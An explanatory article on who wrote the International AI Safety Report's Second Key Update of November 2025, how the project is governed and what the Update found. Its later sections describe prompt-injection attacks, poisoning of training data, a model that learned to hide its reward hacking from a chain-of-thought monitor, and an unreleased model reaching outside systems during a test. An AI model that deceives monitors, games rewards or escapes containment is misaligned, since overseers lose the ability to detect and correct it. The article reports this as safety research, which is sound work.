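# Who wrote the International AI Safety Report's Second Key Update of November 2025

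## What is the Second Key Update, and who commissioned and chaired it?

The Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report came out on 25 November 2025. It is part of a series that the UK government commissioned. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired the update. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl were its lead writers, and eleven other experts formed the writing group.

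The International AI Safety Report reviews the published evidence on what advanced AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how to manage those risks. Full editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026. A Key Update is a short supplement published between editions, and there were two in 2025. The second, subtitled *Technical Safeguards and Risk Management* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), covers what developers, researchers and governments are doing to keep AI systems from causing harm, and how well those efforts work.

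Its subject is general-purpose AI, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define in the glossary of the 2026 Report as AI models or systems that can perform a variety of tasks. A chatbot that writes essays, fixes computer code and describes photographs is general-purpose, unlike a program that only plays chess. A safeguard is a measure meant to keep such a system from causing harm, whether through misuse or malfunction. Examples include training a model to refuse dangerous requests and filtering its output.

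Safeguards are harder to maintain on an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model responds to an input. Anyone who has them can run and alter the model on their own machines, where the developer can't see what they do. Open source is a stricter term that also covers things like source code and training data. A Frontier AI Safety Framework is a company's published policy on how it will test, monitor and control its most capable models. These policies typically take an if-then form, in which the company sets in advance both a level of dangerous ability and the protections it will apply if a model reaches that level.

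### From Bletchley Park to the 2026 Report

The series goes back to the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, the countries present committed in the Bletchley Declaration to building a shared, evidence-based understanding of the risks of "frontier AI", roughly the most capable general-purpose systems. On the second day, they agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on the subject. The UK Government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) lists 29 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union as parties.

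The terms limited the writers to summarising existing research and identifying priorities for more. The writers were not to produce new material or make policy or regulatory recommendations, and they were to finish before the next summit. The UK would set up a Secretariat, and an Expert Advisory Panel of government representatives would advise.

The work had an international mandate, but Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned Bengio to chair the writing group. The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that all the countries attending "welcomed the UK's initiative". The "Chair" in that title is the UK as summit host, not Bengio.

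The UK first published an interim version in May 2024 and presented it at the AI Seoul Summit that month under a longer name, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2024). In the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK Government, 2024), governments affirmed that they meant to use such assessments to guide and align their policies "where appropriate". This is a fairly weak promise, but it is an early sign that the work had an official audience.

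The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed in January 2025. According to the UK Government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), 100 AI experts worked on it, and it was presented at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February. The First Key Update appeared on 15 October 2025 and covered new capabilities and their implications for risk. The Second Key Update followed on 25 November.

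The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026, shortly before the AI Impact Summit in India. It draws on evidence published before December 2025, a cut-off only days after the Second Key Update came out. Its chapter on risk management covers much of the same material as the Update at greater length. The Update's writers left societal resilience, meaning a society's ability to absorb and recover from harm that safeguards fail to prevent, for the 2026 edition.

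The scope of the series has shifted. The 2023 mandate covered frontier AI. The interim report covered general-purpose AI, and the January 2025 edition included bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. For 2026, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of what AI can do, which is close to the scope the Bletchley governments started with.

### Why the team added Key Updates

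The Bletchley governments had asked for a report timed to a summit, and their statement made no provision for supplements. Bengio explained why they were added in his foreword to the First Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). He wrote that AI was moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace", and that significant changes can happen within months and sometimes weeks.

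The Chair and the two lead writers explained this on the same day in an opinion piece for *Transformer*, a publication on AI policy. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) used reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, as their main example. When the first Report came out in January 2025, these models were new and nobody was sure what they would lead to. By October, millions of people were using them every day. They also cited a measure of the longest software tasks, in human working time, that the best AI systems can complete at least half the time. This rose from about 40 minutes in January to over two hours in August, so an official relying on the January figure would have been off by a factor of three within eight months.

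They also argued that people get used to new AI abilities so quickly that they lose track of how fast things are changing. An ability that would have been startling a year earlier gets only a brief mention in a product announcement. On this view, frequent updates are useful even to readers who follow the news, because they provide a fixed point to measure from.

The reasons for a second supplement, on risk management, were a little different. The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report (2025) announced the supplement in *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, where Bengio argued that following capabilities and risks is not enough unless decision-makers also learn what can be done about them, and said the aim was to inform them ahead of the 2026 edition. A more specific prompt was that three leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind,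 had recently put stronger protections on new models because they could not rule out through their own tests that the models might help someone make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues cite this as a reason why work on safeguards had become more important.

### Yoshua Bengio as Chair

Bengio is one of the pioneers of modern deep learning (ChinaTechNews.com, *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum*, 2026). He also won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science. Deep learning means training many-layered neural networks to find patterns in large amounts of data. Nearly all general-purpose AI is based on it, so Bengio leads the review of risks from a technology that his own research helped make possible.

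Bengio was a full professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder and scientific director of Mila, the Quebec AI institute, when the UK appointed him in November 2023. In Mila's *Yoshua Bengio commissioned by the UK*, he said that countries wanting to work together on AI first had to establish "the scientific lay of the land". Two years later he was still a full professor there, but he had become Mila's scientific adviser and was co-president and scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit that does research on AI safety. The contributors' page of the January 2025 Report lists only the university and Mila as his affiliations, while both Key Updates and the 2026 edition also list LawZero.

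In 2026 Bengio also became co-chair of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, alongside the journalist Maria Ressa, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel released its first report on 1 July. It is separate from the Report's similarly named Expert Advisory Panel.

Bengio also has firm public views on the subject under review. At a meeting at UN headquarters in September 2026, he said that if capabilities keep growing and researchers do not solve alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), it is "almost certain" that some AIs will be smart enough to get past human defences. The Report does not make policy recommendations, and Bengio has at times separated his role as Chair from his role as a researcher. In Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio*, he spoke as a researcher when he argued that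 an international agreement on AI is in countries' rational interest.

The Second Key Update states in its disclaimer that the Chair "has ultimate responsibility for it" and oversaw its development from beginning to end. It adds that the text does not necessarily represent the Chair's own views, so the Chair's responsibility is closer to an editor's than a sole author's. Under the UK Government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety principles and procedures*, the Secretariat advises on who should be in the writing group, but the Chair makes the final decision.

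Bengio's 2023 appointment as Chair was for a single report. When that report came out in January 2025, the UK said it had agreed with the participating countries that he would continue as Chair for 2025. Both Key Updates fall within that extension. The 2026 edition, which the team prepared largely during 2025, also names him as Chair.

### The UK government's part

The UK commissioned the Second Key Update and also holds its copyright. The imprint of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) supplement shows that the document is under Crown copyright and is numbered DSIT 2025/042 in DSIT's own research series. Enquiries go to a DSIT address. Anyone may reuse the text under the Open Government Licence if they credit the source.

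The Secretariat is based at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and researches their safety. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and the older documents use that name. The Second Key Update's contributors' page lists eight Secretariat staff at the Institute and five at Mila, in Montreal.

The Secretariat's work goes somewhat beyond administration. Under the rules, it recruits the writing group and, with the countries concerned, forms the Expert Advisory Panel. It convenes the Panel, collects its comments, coordinates the edits that follow, and advises the Chair on making the text suitable for policymakers. The UK Government stated that there was "no industry or government influence over the content" of the January 2025 edition. Readers may discount this assurance a little because that government houses the project, but the rule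 that leaves the choice of writers to the Chair gives it some support.

Britain has said from early on that its hosting is temporary, and it will provide the Secretariat until the participating countries agree on "a suitable long-term international home". In January 2025 the UK Government said the choice of home would draw on talks elsewhere, including those under the UN's Global Digital Compact and in the Network of AI Safety Institutes. It has since withdrawn its web page for the January 2025 edition and sends readers to a separate website for the Report, where updates and later editions are to appear.

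### The position as of December 2026

The February 2026 edition appears to be the latest publication in the series. There is no known announcement of a third Key Update, a 2027 edition, a new Chair or a new host for the Secretariat. The Australian Government's *Second key update* (2025), a web page last revised on 1 June 2026, still describes the update as the second of two.

The gap that led to the Key Updates, between the first Report and the First Key Update, lasted eight and a half months. Ten months have now passed since February without a new publication, in a year when AI has if anything moved faster. By the reasoning Bengio, Clare and Prunkl gave in October 2025, a new supplement seems due.

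The interim report and both full editions each came out ahead of a summit. The next obvious occasion is the 2027 summit, which Switzerland will host in Geneva, according to ANI's *Switzerland to Host 2027 World AI Summit in Geneva* (2026). The summits have no permanent staff, though, and Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) criticise their informal governance and "ad hoc secretariat" in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*. Bengio and two members of the Report's Secretariat at Mila are among the co-authors.

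The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a firmer timetable. It is due to follow its *Preliminary Report* with an annual report in time for a UN meeting on AI governance in New York in May 2027. In the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues treat the UN panel's work as complementing their own narrower review. There is no sign so far that the UN will take over the Report or its Secretariat.

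## Who wrote the text, and what did advisers and governments contribute?

Clare, Prunkl and the eleven members of the writing group drafted the Second Key Update. Another 23 researchers and policy experts advised them, and a panel of government nominees gave technical feedback. Most of the writers work at universities or nonprofits, and none is listed as working for a company that builds leading AI models.

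### The thirteen writers

The affiliations below come from the 2026 Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which all thirteen also contributed.

| Writer | Affiliation | Field | Role in the 2026 Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stephen Clare | Independent | AI governance, international security | Lead writer |
| Carina Prunkl | Inria | Philosophy and ethics of AI | Lead writer |
| Maksym Andriushchenko | ELLIS Institute Tübingen | Attacks on AI models and defences against them | Chapter lead |
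| Ben Bucknall | University of Oxford | Technical tools for AI governance | Chapter lead |
| Malcolm Murray | SaferAI | Risk management | Chapter lead |
| Philip Fox | KIRA Center | AI policy | Core writer |
| Nestor Maslej | Stanford University | Data on AI progress | Core writer |
| Conor McGlynn | Harvard University | Technology policy | Core writer |
| Shalaleh Rismani | Mila | Safety engineering for AI | Core writer |
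| Stephen Casper | Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | Safeguards and their weaknesses | Writing group |
| Jessica Newman | University of California, Berkeley | Risk-management standards | Writing group |
| Sören Mindermann | Mila | Machine learning, AI safety | Scientific adviser to the Chair |
| Daniel Privitera | KIRA Center | AI policy | Special adviser to the Chair |

The group's expertise fits the subject well. Part of the Update is about technical safeguards, which Andriushchenko and Casper both develop and try to circumvent. Andriushchenko helped develop the "circuit breakers" method, which interrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce something harmful. Casper worked on a 2025 study in which researchers removed text about dangerous biology from a model's training data, aiming for an open-weight model that would still lack this knowledge even if someone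 tried to retrain it. Bucknall's field, technical AI governance, includes the tools that regulators and outside researchers need to check developers' claims.

The rest of the Update is about how companies and governments manage risk. Murray works at SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates AI companies on their risk management. Newman has helped write a risk-management standard for general-purpose AI, and Rismani studies how to apply hazard analysis, a method from older kinds of engineering, to AI systems. Maslej has edited Stanford's AI Index, an annual collection of data about the field. McGlynn works on technology policy at Harvard. Fox and Privitera are from the KIRA Center, a think tank in Berlin.

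The two lead writers are generalists by comparison. Clare has worked on AI governance and on the risk of war between great powers. Prunkl is a philosopher who has written about how AI affects human autonomy.

The Update doesn't credit individual sections, so nobody outside the team can tell who drafted each one. *Inside The Second International AI Safety Report* (2026), an event page from the Washington think tank CSIS, credits Casper with the section on technical safeguards in the 2026 Report. That section covers many of the same topics as the Update, so Casper may well have drafted the matching part of the Update too, but this is a guess.

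The Update's contributors' page lists Privitera and Mindermann under the label "Interim Lead 2026". According to a note in the 2026 Report, the two advised the Chair during that report's planning phase, from February to July 2025, and were consultants to the team after that. The label almost certainly refers to this planning work, which ended four months before the Update came out. They were not temporary leaders of the Update. In the January 2025 edition, Privitera was lead writer and Mindermann was scientific lead, a title Knott (2025) also uses in the lecture *2025 AI Safety Report*.

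### Who appoints the writers and settles the wording

The rules for the series date from February 2024. Under the UK Government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the Chair appoints the writers and senior advisers, and has the final decision on a report's scope and content, "including wording in the final version". The senior advisers give the writers "direction, advice, and support".

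The rules require the team to publish the contributors' names, and the contributors "assume shared credit". The Update's author list includes the Chair, all 13 writers and all 23 senior advisers (37 people). Someone who drafted several pages and someone who commented on a draft therefore both count as authors.

These procedures cover only the interim and full versions of the first report. The UK was supposed to review and update them before any further report. The UK Government updated the web page that carries them in July 2025, but it recorded the change as a new list of Panel members. There are no known procedures for the Key Updates.

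The team probably still followed the earlier rules. The Update's disclaimer repeats the rule on the Chair's "ultimate responsibility" almost word for word, and the contributors fall into the same groups as before. The 2026 Report describes a similar division of labour, in which reviewers comment and the writing team decides which comments to act on.

### The senior advisers

Fifteen of the 23 senior advisers are computer scientists or engineers:

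- **North America:** Geoffrey Hinton (University of Toronto), Stuart Russell (University of California, Berkeley), Arvind Narayanan (Princeton) and Thomas Dietterich (Oregon State).
- **Europe:** Bernhard Schölkopf (ELLIS Institute Tübingen), Gaël Varoquaux (Inria), Fredrik Heintz (Linköping), Susan Leavy (University College Dublin), Nick Jennings (Loughborough), John McDermid (York) and Gopal Ramchurn (Responsible AI UK).
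- **China and Latin America:** Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang (both Tsinghua), Teresa Ludermir (Federal University of Pernambuco) and Alvaro Soto (Pontifical Catholic University of Chile).

The other eight work mainly on economics, law, standards or public policy. They are Daron Acemoglu (MIT), Helen Margetts (Oxford), Alondra Nelson (Institute for Advanced Study), Marietje Schaake (Stanford), Lee Tiedrich (Duke), Vidushi Marda (AI Collaborative), Jane Munga (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace) and Clara Neppel (IEEE, the engineers' association). The 2026 Report has the same 23 people, plus Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon.

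These people disagree about a lot. Hinton has warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and Russell has argued for years that the standard way of building AI, by giving a machine a fixed objective, is dangerous. Narayanan has argued that AI is better understood as a "normal technology" that will spread slowly and that existing kinds of institutions can handle. Acemoglu, an economist and Nobel laureate, has been sceptical of forecasts of large productivity gains and worries more about jobs and inequality.

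That range makes it harder for one school of thought to shape a draft without anyone objecting. Still, all 23 may not agree with the result, and the disclaimer covers them too. There is no public record of what any of them said about the drafts or what the writers changed in response.

### What "more than 100 experts" refers to

The Update's Chair and writers total 14 people, or 69 with its senior advisers and government nominees. A reader of the press release for the Update could easily think that 100 people wrote it, because the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report described the Report there as "authored by a diverse group of over 100 independent experts".

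The figure applies to the Report as a whole, and even there "authored" overstates the experts' role. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), more than 100 experts guided the work and a team of just over 30 wrote it. Its list of 92 authors doesn't show who wrote the text either, because it includes the government nominees, whose job was to comment.

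### The Expert Advisory Panel

Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel. The UK's membership list from 4 July 2025, titled *International AI Safety Report*, shows seats for 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. The seats for Australia and the Philippines were vacant at the time.

Each government or organisation picks its own nominee, and their backgrounds vary. China's is Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Japan's is Hiroaki Kitano, chief technology officer of Sony. Canada nominated its chief science adviser, Mona Nemer, and the UN nominated its technology envoy, Amandeep Gill. Some of the others are civil servants, including the UK's Chris Johnson, chief scientific adviser in the department that commissioned the Report.

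Both vacant seats were filled by November. Australia's representative for the Update was Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency CSIRO, according to the Australian Government. The government also lists the Gradient Institute, Old Ways New, Harmony Intelligence and Good Ancestors Policy as contributors from Australian civil society and industry.

The Panel gives only technical feedback and does not endorse any policy. Under the 2024 rules, it comments on drafts and meets at least twice while a report is being prepared, with the Chair presiding. The Chair and the Secretariat look for consensus. If they can't find it, the Chair decides, and members who still disagree may ask for a footnote or an appendix recording their view. Governments have much more power over the UN climate panel's summaries for policymakers, which they approve line by line.

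Feedback can still change the text. In Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’*, Ciarán Seoighe, then Ireland's member, described one case from the January 2025 edition. Ireland objected that early drafts did not deal properly with AI's effects on human rights, and the team addressed this in later versions. Seoighe called it "only one small part" of the Irish input. No similar public account exists for the Update, so the Panel's effect on it is unknown.

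A body under tighter government control might carry more political weight, but it would probably also be slower and more cautious. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) considered this trade-off when the UN was planning its own scientific panel, and warned that tying the UN's process too closely to the independent report could slow or compromise the report and make the UN's process less inclusive. Carnegie has some connection to the report, since Munga works there.

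Besides giving feedback, panel members "share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries", according to the July list. Their governments are also among the more than 30 "countries and international organisations" that back the Report, according to the press release. In the 2026 edition, these are 29 countries and three organisations, so fewer than 30 are countries. Backing means supporting the project, and according to the disclaimers, the text does not necessarily represent the governments' views.

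### The United States

The United States is the country missing from the 2026 Report. Saif Khan represented it for the January 2025 Report, and the July 2025 list gives Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel at the Commerce Department, as the US representative. The Update's contributors' page has no US member, and its 32 names are the same as those in the 2026 Report.

When that Report came out in February 2026, Bengio confirmed that the US had commented on earlier versions but declined to back the final one. Nobody has established why. The US may have objected to the content, or it may have been retreating from international agreements more widely, having left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January. The Commerce Department did not respond to a request for comment.

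The empty seat in November may have been an early sign of this refusal. It could also mean that one official had left and nobody had named another, which is why Australia and the Philippines were missing in July. There is no known US statement for or against the Update. Either way, the loss was mostly symbolic, because the text never needed any government's approval. American researchers were also well represented, with four of the thirteen writers at American universities.

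### How independent is the text?

The 2026 Report says that its writing team "jointly had full discretion over its content". The rules support a similar claim for the Update, since no government or company can veto a sentence. Four things complicate this claim, though none shows that anyone distorted the text.

The First Key Update states in its disclaimer that the text "does not represent" the views of the Chair, the contributors or the governments behind it. Taken literally, this is strange, since the Chair has the final say on the wording and presumably agrees with much of it. The Second Key Update changed the phrase to "does not necessarily represent", and the 2026 Report keeps that version. The newer phrase is more accurate, and the change was probably just a correction.

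Bengio's own politics are a bigger issue. The Update, like the rest of the series, makes no policy recommendations. Ten months later, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio called for licences for frontier AI, compulsory liability insurance, reporting of all security incidents and international agreements. He also wanted developers to prove to independent experts that a system is safe before they train or deploy it.

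None of these demands appears as a recommendation in the Update. The closest it comes is in its conclusion, where it calls better ways of measuring safeguards "essential". That is a call for research, which the Bletchley mandate allowed. Bengio told Transformer in 2026 that AI's abilities were advancing much faster than ways of managing the risks, and that it was now up to policymakers to respond. Still, someone who wants licensing stands to gain from a report that finds voluntary measures inadequate, and the Update does point out weaknesses in them. It cites its evidence, so readers can check whether the criticism is fair.

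The writers also cite their own work. Casper co-wrote at least four works in the reference list, Bucknall co-wrote one of these, and Andriushchenko co-wrote another paper. One of Casper's four, a statement of research priorities drawn up in Singapore, also lists Bengio, Mindermann, Russell and Zhang as authors. The field is so small that it would be hard to find experts on safeguards who had not written some of the literature. Two of the works survey unsolved problems, so citing them does little to promote the writers' own methods. But in the case of the circuit-breakers paper and the data-filtering study, a writer was helping to review a method he had helped develop.

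The team is more open about industry research than about its contributors' own papers. An asterisk marks any reference that an AI company published, and any preprint with at least half its authors at for-profit AI companies. Eight of the first 25 references have one. This is good practice, because companies often have the only detailed data on their own models and also have a reason to present it favourably. Papers by the Update's contributors have no such mark, so a reader has to compare names to find them.

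All the institutions in the table of writers are in Europe or North America. Experts from Africa, Asia and Latin America contribute as senior advisers or Panel members, who can comment on a draft but do not write it. The 2024 rules call for "a breadth of views" and, where relevant, a diversity of backgrounds. The Update meets the first better than the second, at least among its writers.

No critic appears to have published an objection to the Update's list of contributors, but the UN panel that Bengio co-chairs has been criticized. In Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, the critics accept the members' integrity but object that the panel did not explain how it chose and ranked its topics. They argue that it gave most space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which are also the research interests of some of its best-known members. This criticism applies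 less to the Update, which has a narrower and openly stated subject. But the Update's Chair also sets its scope, and the public explanation of why this subject came next is brief.

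## What did the Update conclude, and how have its conclusions held up?

The Second Key Update concluded that safeguards for general-purpose AI improved in 2025, but that it was still uncertain how well they prevent harm in the real world. Most of its technical findings still hold in December 2026. The main changes since then are in how companies manage risk. California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework, while one review found that four leading companies had weakened or dropped promises to pause development.

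In the *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) give two reasons for the uncertainty. Models change so fast that researchers struggle to test safeguards under realistic conditions, and the field has few shared ways of measuring how well a safeguard works. They also report "significant disagreement" about whether current approaches are good enough. This cautious conclusion would be hard to prove wrong, but it means that an official can learn little about how safe a model is from a long list of safeguards.

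### Defence-in-depth

Every known safeguard fails some of the time, so developers use several at once. This strategy is defence-in-depth, and Bengio and colleagues illustrate it with slices of Swiss cheese, where a hole in one slice usually has solid cheese behind it. They describe four layers:

- **Training:** Developers shape the model itself, for example by training it on people's ratings of its answers or by removing dangerous material from its training data.
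- **Deployment:** Filters and monitors around the model catch harmful requests and answers.
- **Post-deployment monitoring:** Watermarks and other tracing tools help people find out which model produced something and how it spread.
- **Societal resilience:** Society copes with the harm that gets through.

An invented example shows why layers help. Suppose 1,000 attacks reach a system with three layers, and each layer misses 20% of what reaches it. The first layer lets 200 attacks through, the second lets through 40 of those, and the third lets through 8. The system misses only 0.8% of attacks (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008).

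The 0.8% figure is close to a best case because it assumes that the layers fail independently, and real attackers have every reason to break that assumption. An attack that gets past the first layer may be good at getting past the others too. If the second and third layers each miss 60% of what reaches them, 72 attacks in 1,000 get through instead of 8. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which attacks designed to break each layer in turn defeated systems with several layers.

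Defence-in-depth is still the standard approach in late 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, uses the phrase as the heading of its main part. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on training, safeguards that work while the model is running, and monitoring after launch. These sections are close to the Update's first three layers.

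OpenAI has also added a layer of protection that the Update barely covers. It contains models that are still in research in sandboxes, which are computing environments cut off from other systems. OpenAI tightened its research systems in August 2026 after an unreleased model reached outside systems during an internal cybersecurity test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Its new monitoring takes about 20% in extra computing, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

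### Prompt injection

The Update's best-known statistic, from developers' data, is that prompt injection attacks still worked about half the time when the attacker had ten attempts. These attacks use input designed to make an AI system act against its safeguards or instructions.

The data come from a public competition that Zou, Lin and colleagues ran on an online platform called Gray Swan Arena and described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Participants competed for prize money by trying to make AI agents break their rules. In one example, an assistant disclosed another patient's medical records. More than 60,000 attacks succeeded. The Update's chart covers major models released between April 2024 and July 2025 and counts an attack as successful if any of ten attempts works. The success rate fell slightly over that period but stayed high.

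A 50% success rate over ten attempts can result from a much lower success rate per attempt. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, all ten fail with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰. Setting this to 0.5 gives *p* = 1 − 0.5^(1/10), or about 6.7%. A defence that stops 93% of attempts would therefore fail at least once in ten attempts about half the time, and at least once in 50 attempts about 97% of the time.

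Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from their failures and some targets are weaker than others. If every attempt succeeded against half the targets and none succeeded against the other half, the success rate would be 50% for one attempt as well as for ten. The ten-attempt figure alone shows only that the average single attempt succeeds between 5% and 50% of the time.

The press release for the Update presents this finding about prompt injection as a general failure rate for safeguards. In it, the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report wrote that skilled attackers who get ten tries can defeat safeguards about half the time. The data don't show, for example, how often a filter for questions about biological weapons fails. The Update's own highlights use similarly broad wording, but the context is clearer there because the preceding sentence is about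 prompt injection.

The 50% figure is also out of date, because the newest model in the data came out in July 2025. A fair comparison with the models of late 2026 would require running the same test on them. But developers still treat deliberate attacks as a problem. Google's October 2026 report has separate assessments of how well its safeguards resist attackers seeking help with cyberattacks and with chemical or biological harm.

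### Poisoned training data

Attackers can also poison a model's training data with malicious documents so that the model misbehaves later, often only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Bengio and colleagues report that as few as 250 documents can be enough.

The finding comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to control some percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison because they learn from more text. Souly and colleagues tested this by training models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The number of malicious documents needed stayed about the same, even though the largest training set was over 40 times the size of the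 smallest.

This is strong evidence that adding clean data doesn't weaken the attack at these model sizes. Leading models are much larger than 13 billion parameters, though, so applying the result to them is an extrapolation. An attacker would also have to get the documents past any filtering by the developer. No known later study has overturned the finding.

Developers can cause a related problem by accident. The Update describes models that gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects after researchers trained them further, or fine-tuned them, to write insecure code. Because a narrow change to a model can have broad effects, it is hard to know what to test afterwards.

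### Open-weight models

The Second Key Update found that the best open-weight models in November 2025 were less than a year behind the best closed ones, and that the gap had narrowed over time. This finding still holds in late 2026, as the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are some months behind.

The gap matters because it limits how long a closed model's protections can contain a dangerous ability. A developer can filter and monitor use of its own service, but if an open-weight model gains the same ability a few months later, anyone can run it without those protections. Bengio and colleagues reported that modified open-weight image models had already become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

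Researchers have tried to build protection into the weights themselves. One method, unlearning, aims to remove harmful knowledge from a trained model, but further training on fewer than 100 examples can bring it back. Filtering the knowledge out of the training data seems to last longer. It works better at preventing complex tasks such as weapon development than simple behaviour such as offensive language. It can also remove useful abilities, since knowledge of coding helps both programmers and cyberattackers. The Update calls the protections for open-weight models "immature", but notes that openness helps outside researchers study models and find their flaws.

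### Monitoring what models write

Reasoning models write out their intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, which a monitor can check for signs of bad behaviour. In the Update, Bengio and colleagues warned that if developers train a model on its chain of thought, it may learn to hide suspicious steps and still misbehave. This warning has since gained direct support.

Google saw this happen in a small training run that was not part of any released model. It had accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's safety report. Terms related to reward hacking (getting a good score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly) became 61% less frequent, but signs of it in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning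 them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

In a comparable run without this pressure, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them. This was one small experiment, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other models. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the experiment as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI is also relying more on this kind of monitoring, and *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) lists expanding it among the company's new safeguards.

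The Update is also cautious about watermarks, which are subtle patterns that mark content as AI-generated. A watermark can be a statistical preference for certain words, a pattern in an image's pixels or a signal in a sound file. Watermarking methods improved in 2025, but people can still remove or forge the marks with fairly simple processing. The presence or absence of a watermark therefore doesn't prove whether a person or an AI made an image. Watermarks are most useful when nobody has tried to tamper with them, and no known method has solved the problem of tampering since.

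### Company safety frameworks

By November 2025 at least 12 companies had published or announced a Frontier AI Safety Framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. More than half of the frameworks dated from that year.

The Australian Government misreports this on its page about the Update, saying that 12 companies published frameworks "in 2025". Twelve was the running total, which included companies that first published in earlier years, such as Anthropic in 2023.

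The frameworks differ in scope and detail. Besides tests and if-then thresholds, they commonly cover how the company will prevent theft of its model weights and what it will do if a risk is too high, such as restricting access or delaying a release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, also lists conditions for halting development, schedules for testing, and internal and external oversight.

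Bengio and colleagues point out two main weaknesses. The first is that many of the measures are voluntary, and one study they cite found that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, doing best on marking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights. The second is that a company may set a threshold, promising to act when a model reaches a certain ability, without showing how much real-world harm that ability would cause or how much risk the company considers acceptable.

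Events in 2026 confirmed the worry about voluntary promises. In July the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic AI risks, published a new edition of its AI Safety Index. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their systems approached danger thresholds. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

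The grades deserve some caution. Seven reviewers scored nine companies on 37 indicators, largely from public documents, and four of the companies did not answer the institute's survey. Several reviewers have strong concerns about advanced AI. One of them, Stuart Russell, was also a senior adviser on the Update, so the index is not a fully independent check on it. Mistral objected that the method penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add the controls they need. This is a reasonable point about responsible customers, but it doesn't address people who want to remove the controls. The finding about pause commitments is less open to dispute than the grades, since anyone can check it by comparing the old and new versions of a policy.

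OpenAI also slowed down in August 2026, when it had early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its framework. It paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful behaviour, while it strengthened its safeguards. At the same time, it began rewriting the framework. A company may well learn something new as a model nears a threshold, but that is also when it has the most to gain from loosening the rules.

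### Laws and government frameworks

The Update describes several early efforts by governments and international organisations, including a reporting framework from the G7 and the OECD, China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. South Korea's Basic Act on AI and guidance from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) also include measures such as labelling and testing before release. Most of these efforts dated from 2025, and the Update said it was too early to judge whether they would work.

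The Update doesn't discuss what may be the most important American example, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The governor signed it on 29 September 2025, two months before the Update came out. The law appears in the list of references, but under the number that the text gives for China's framework, which looks like an editing mistake.

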